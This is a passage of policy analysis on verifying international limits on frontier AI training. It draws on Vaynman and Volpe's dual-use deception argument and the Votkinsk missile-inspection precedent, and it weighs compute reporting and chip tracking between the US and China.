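In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the conflict is worse for some technologies than for others, depending on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how extensively the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating, and if the technology is in wide use, a close look also shows them much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Long-range missiles avoid both problems, so inspectors can count them without learning much else.

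Frontier AI is hard to inspect without exposing secrets. To find out whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, an inspector might have to examine the code, data and weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The same building might also hold a bank's records and an army's plans. Rival governments already accuse each other of spying, and each would assume that some of the inspectors were spies.

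States have found ways to show inspectors only what they need to see. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union had to stop making one type of missile, but its factory at Votkinsk went on making a permitted one that looked similar. American inspectors at the gate could X-ray the containers leaving the factory and see enough of each missile to identify its type. An equivalent for AI would report how much computing a cluster had done in one training run without revealing the model.

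This could work for a limit on very large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. It would not reveal better algorithms or a model that a laboratory had copied. It also would not help with the promise that Bessent described after Shenzhen, because whether an officer decides on a strike or just approves a machine's recommendation depends on software and habits inside a command post, which neither army would let the other inspect.

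Chips could do some of the reporting automatically, but each side would have to trust them, and Beijing is already suspicious of Nvidia's. American politicians' proposals to track exported chips to catch smugglers have probably added to that suspicion. China may also have fewer American chips to inspect. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own.
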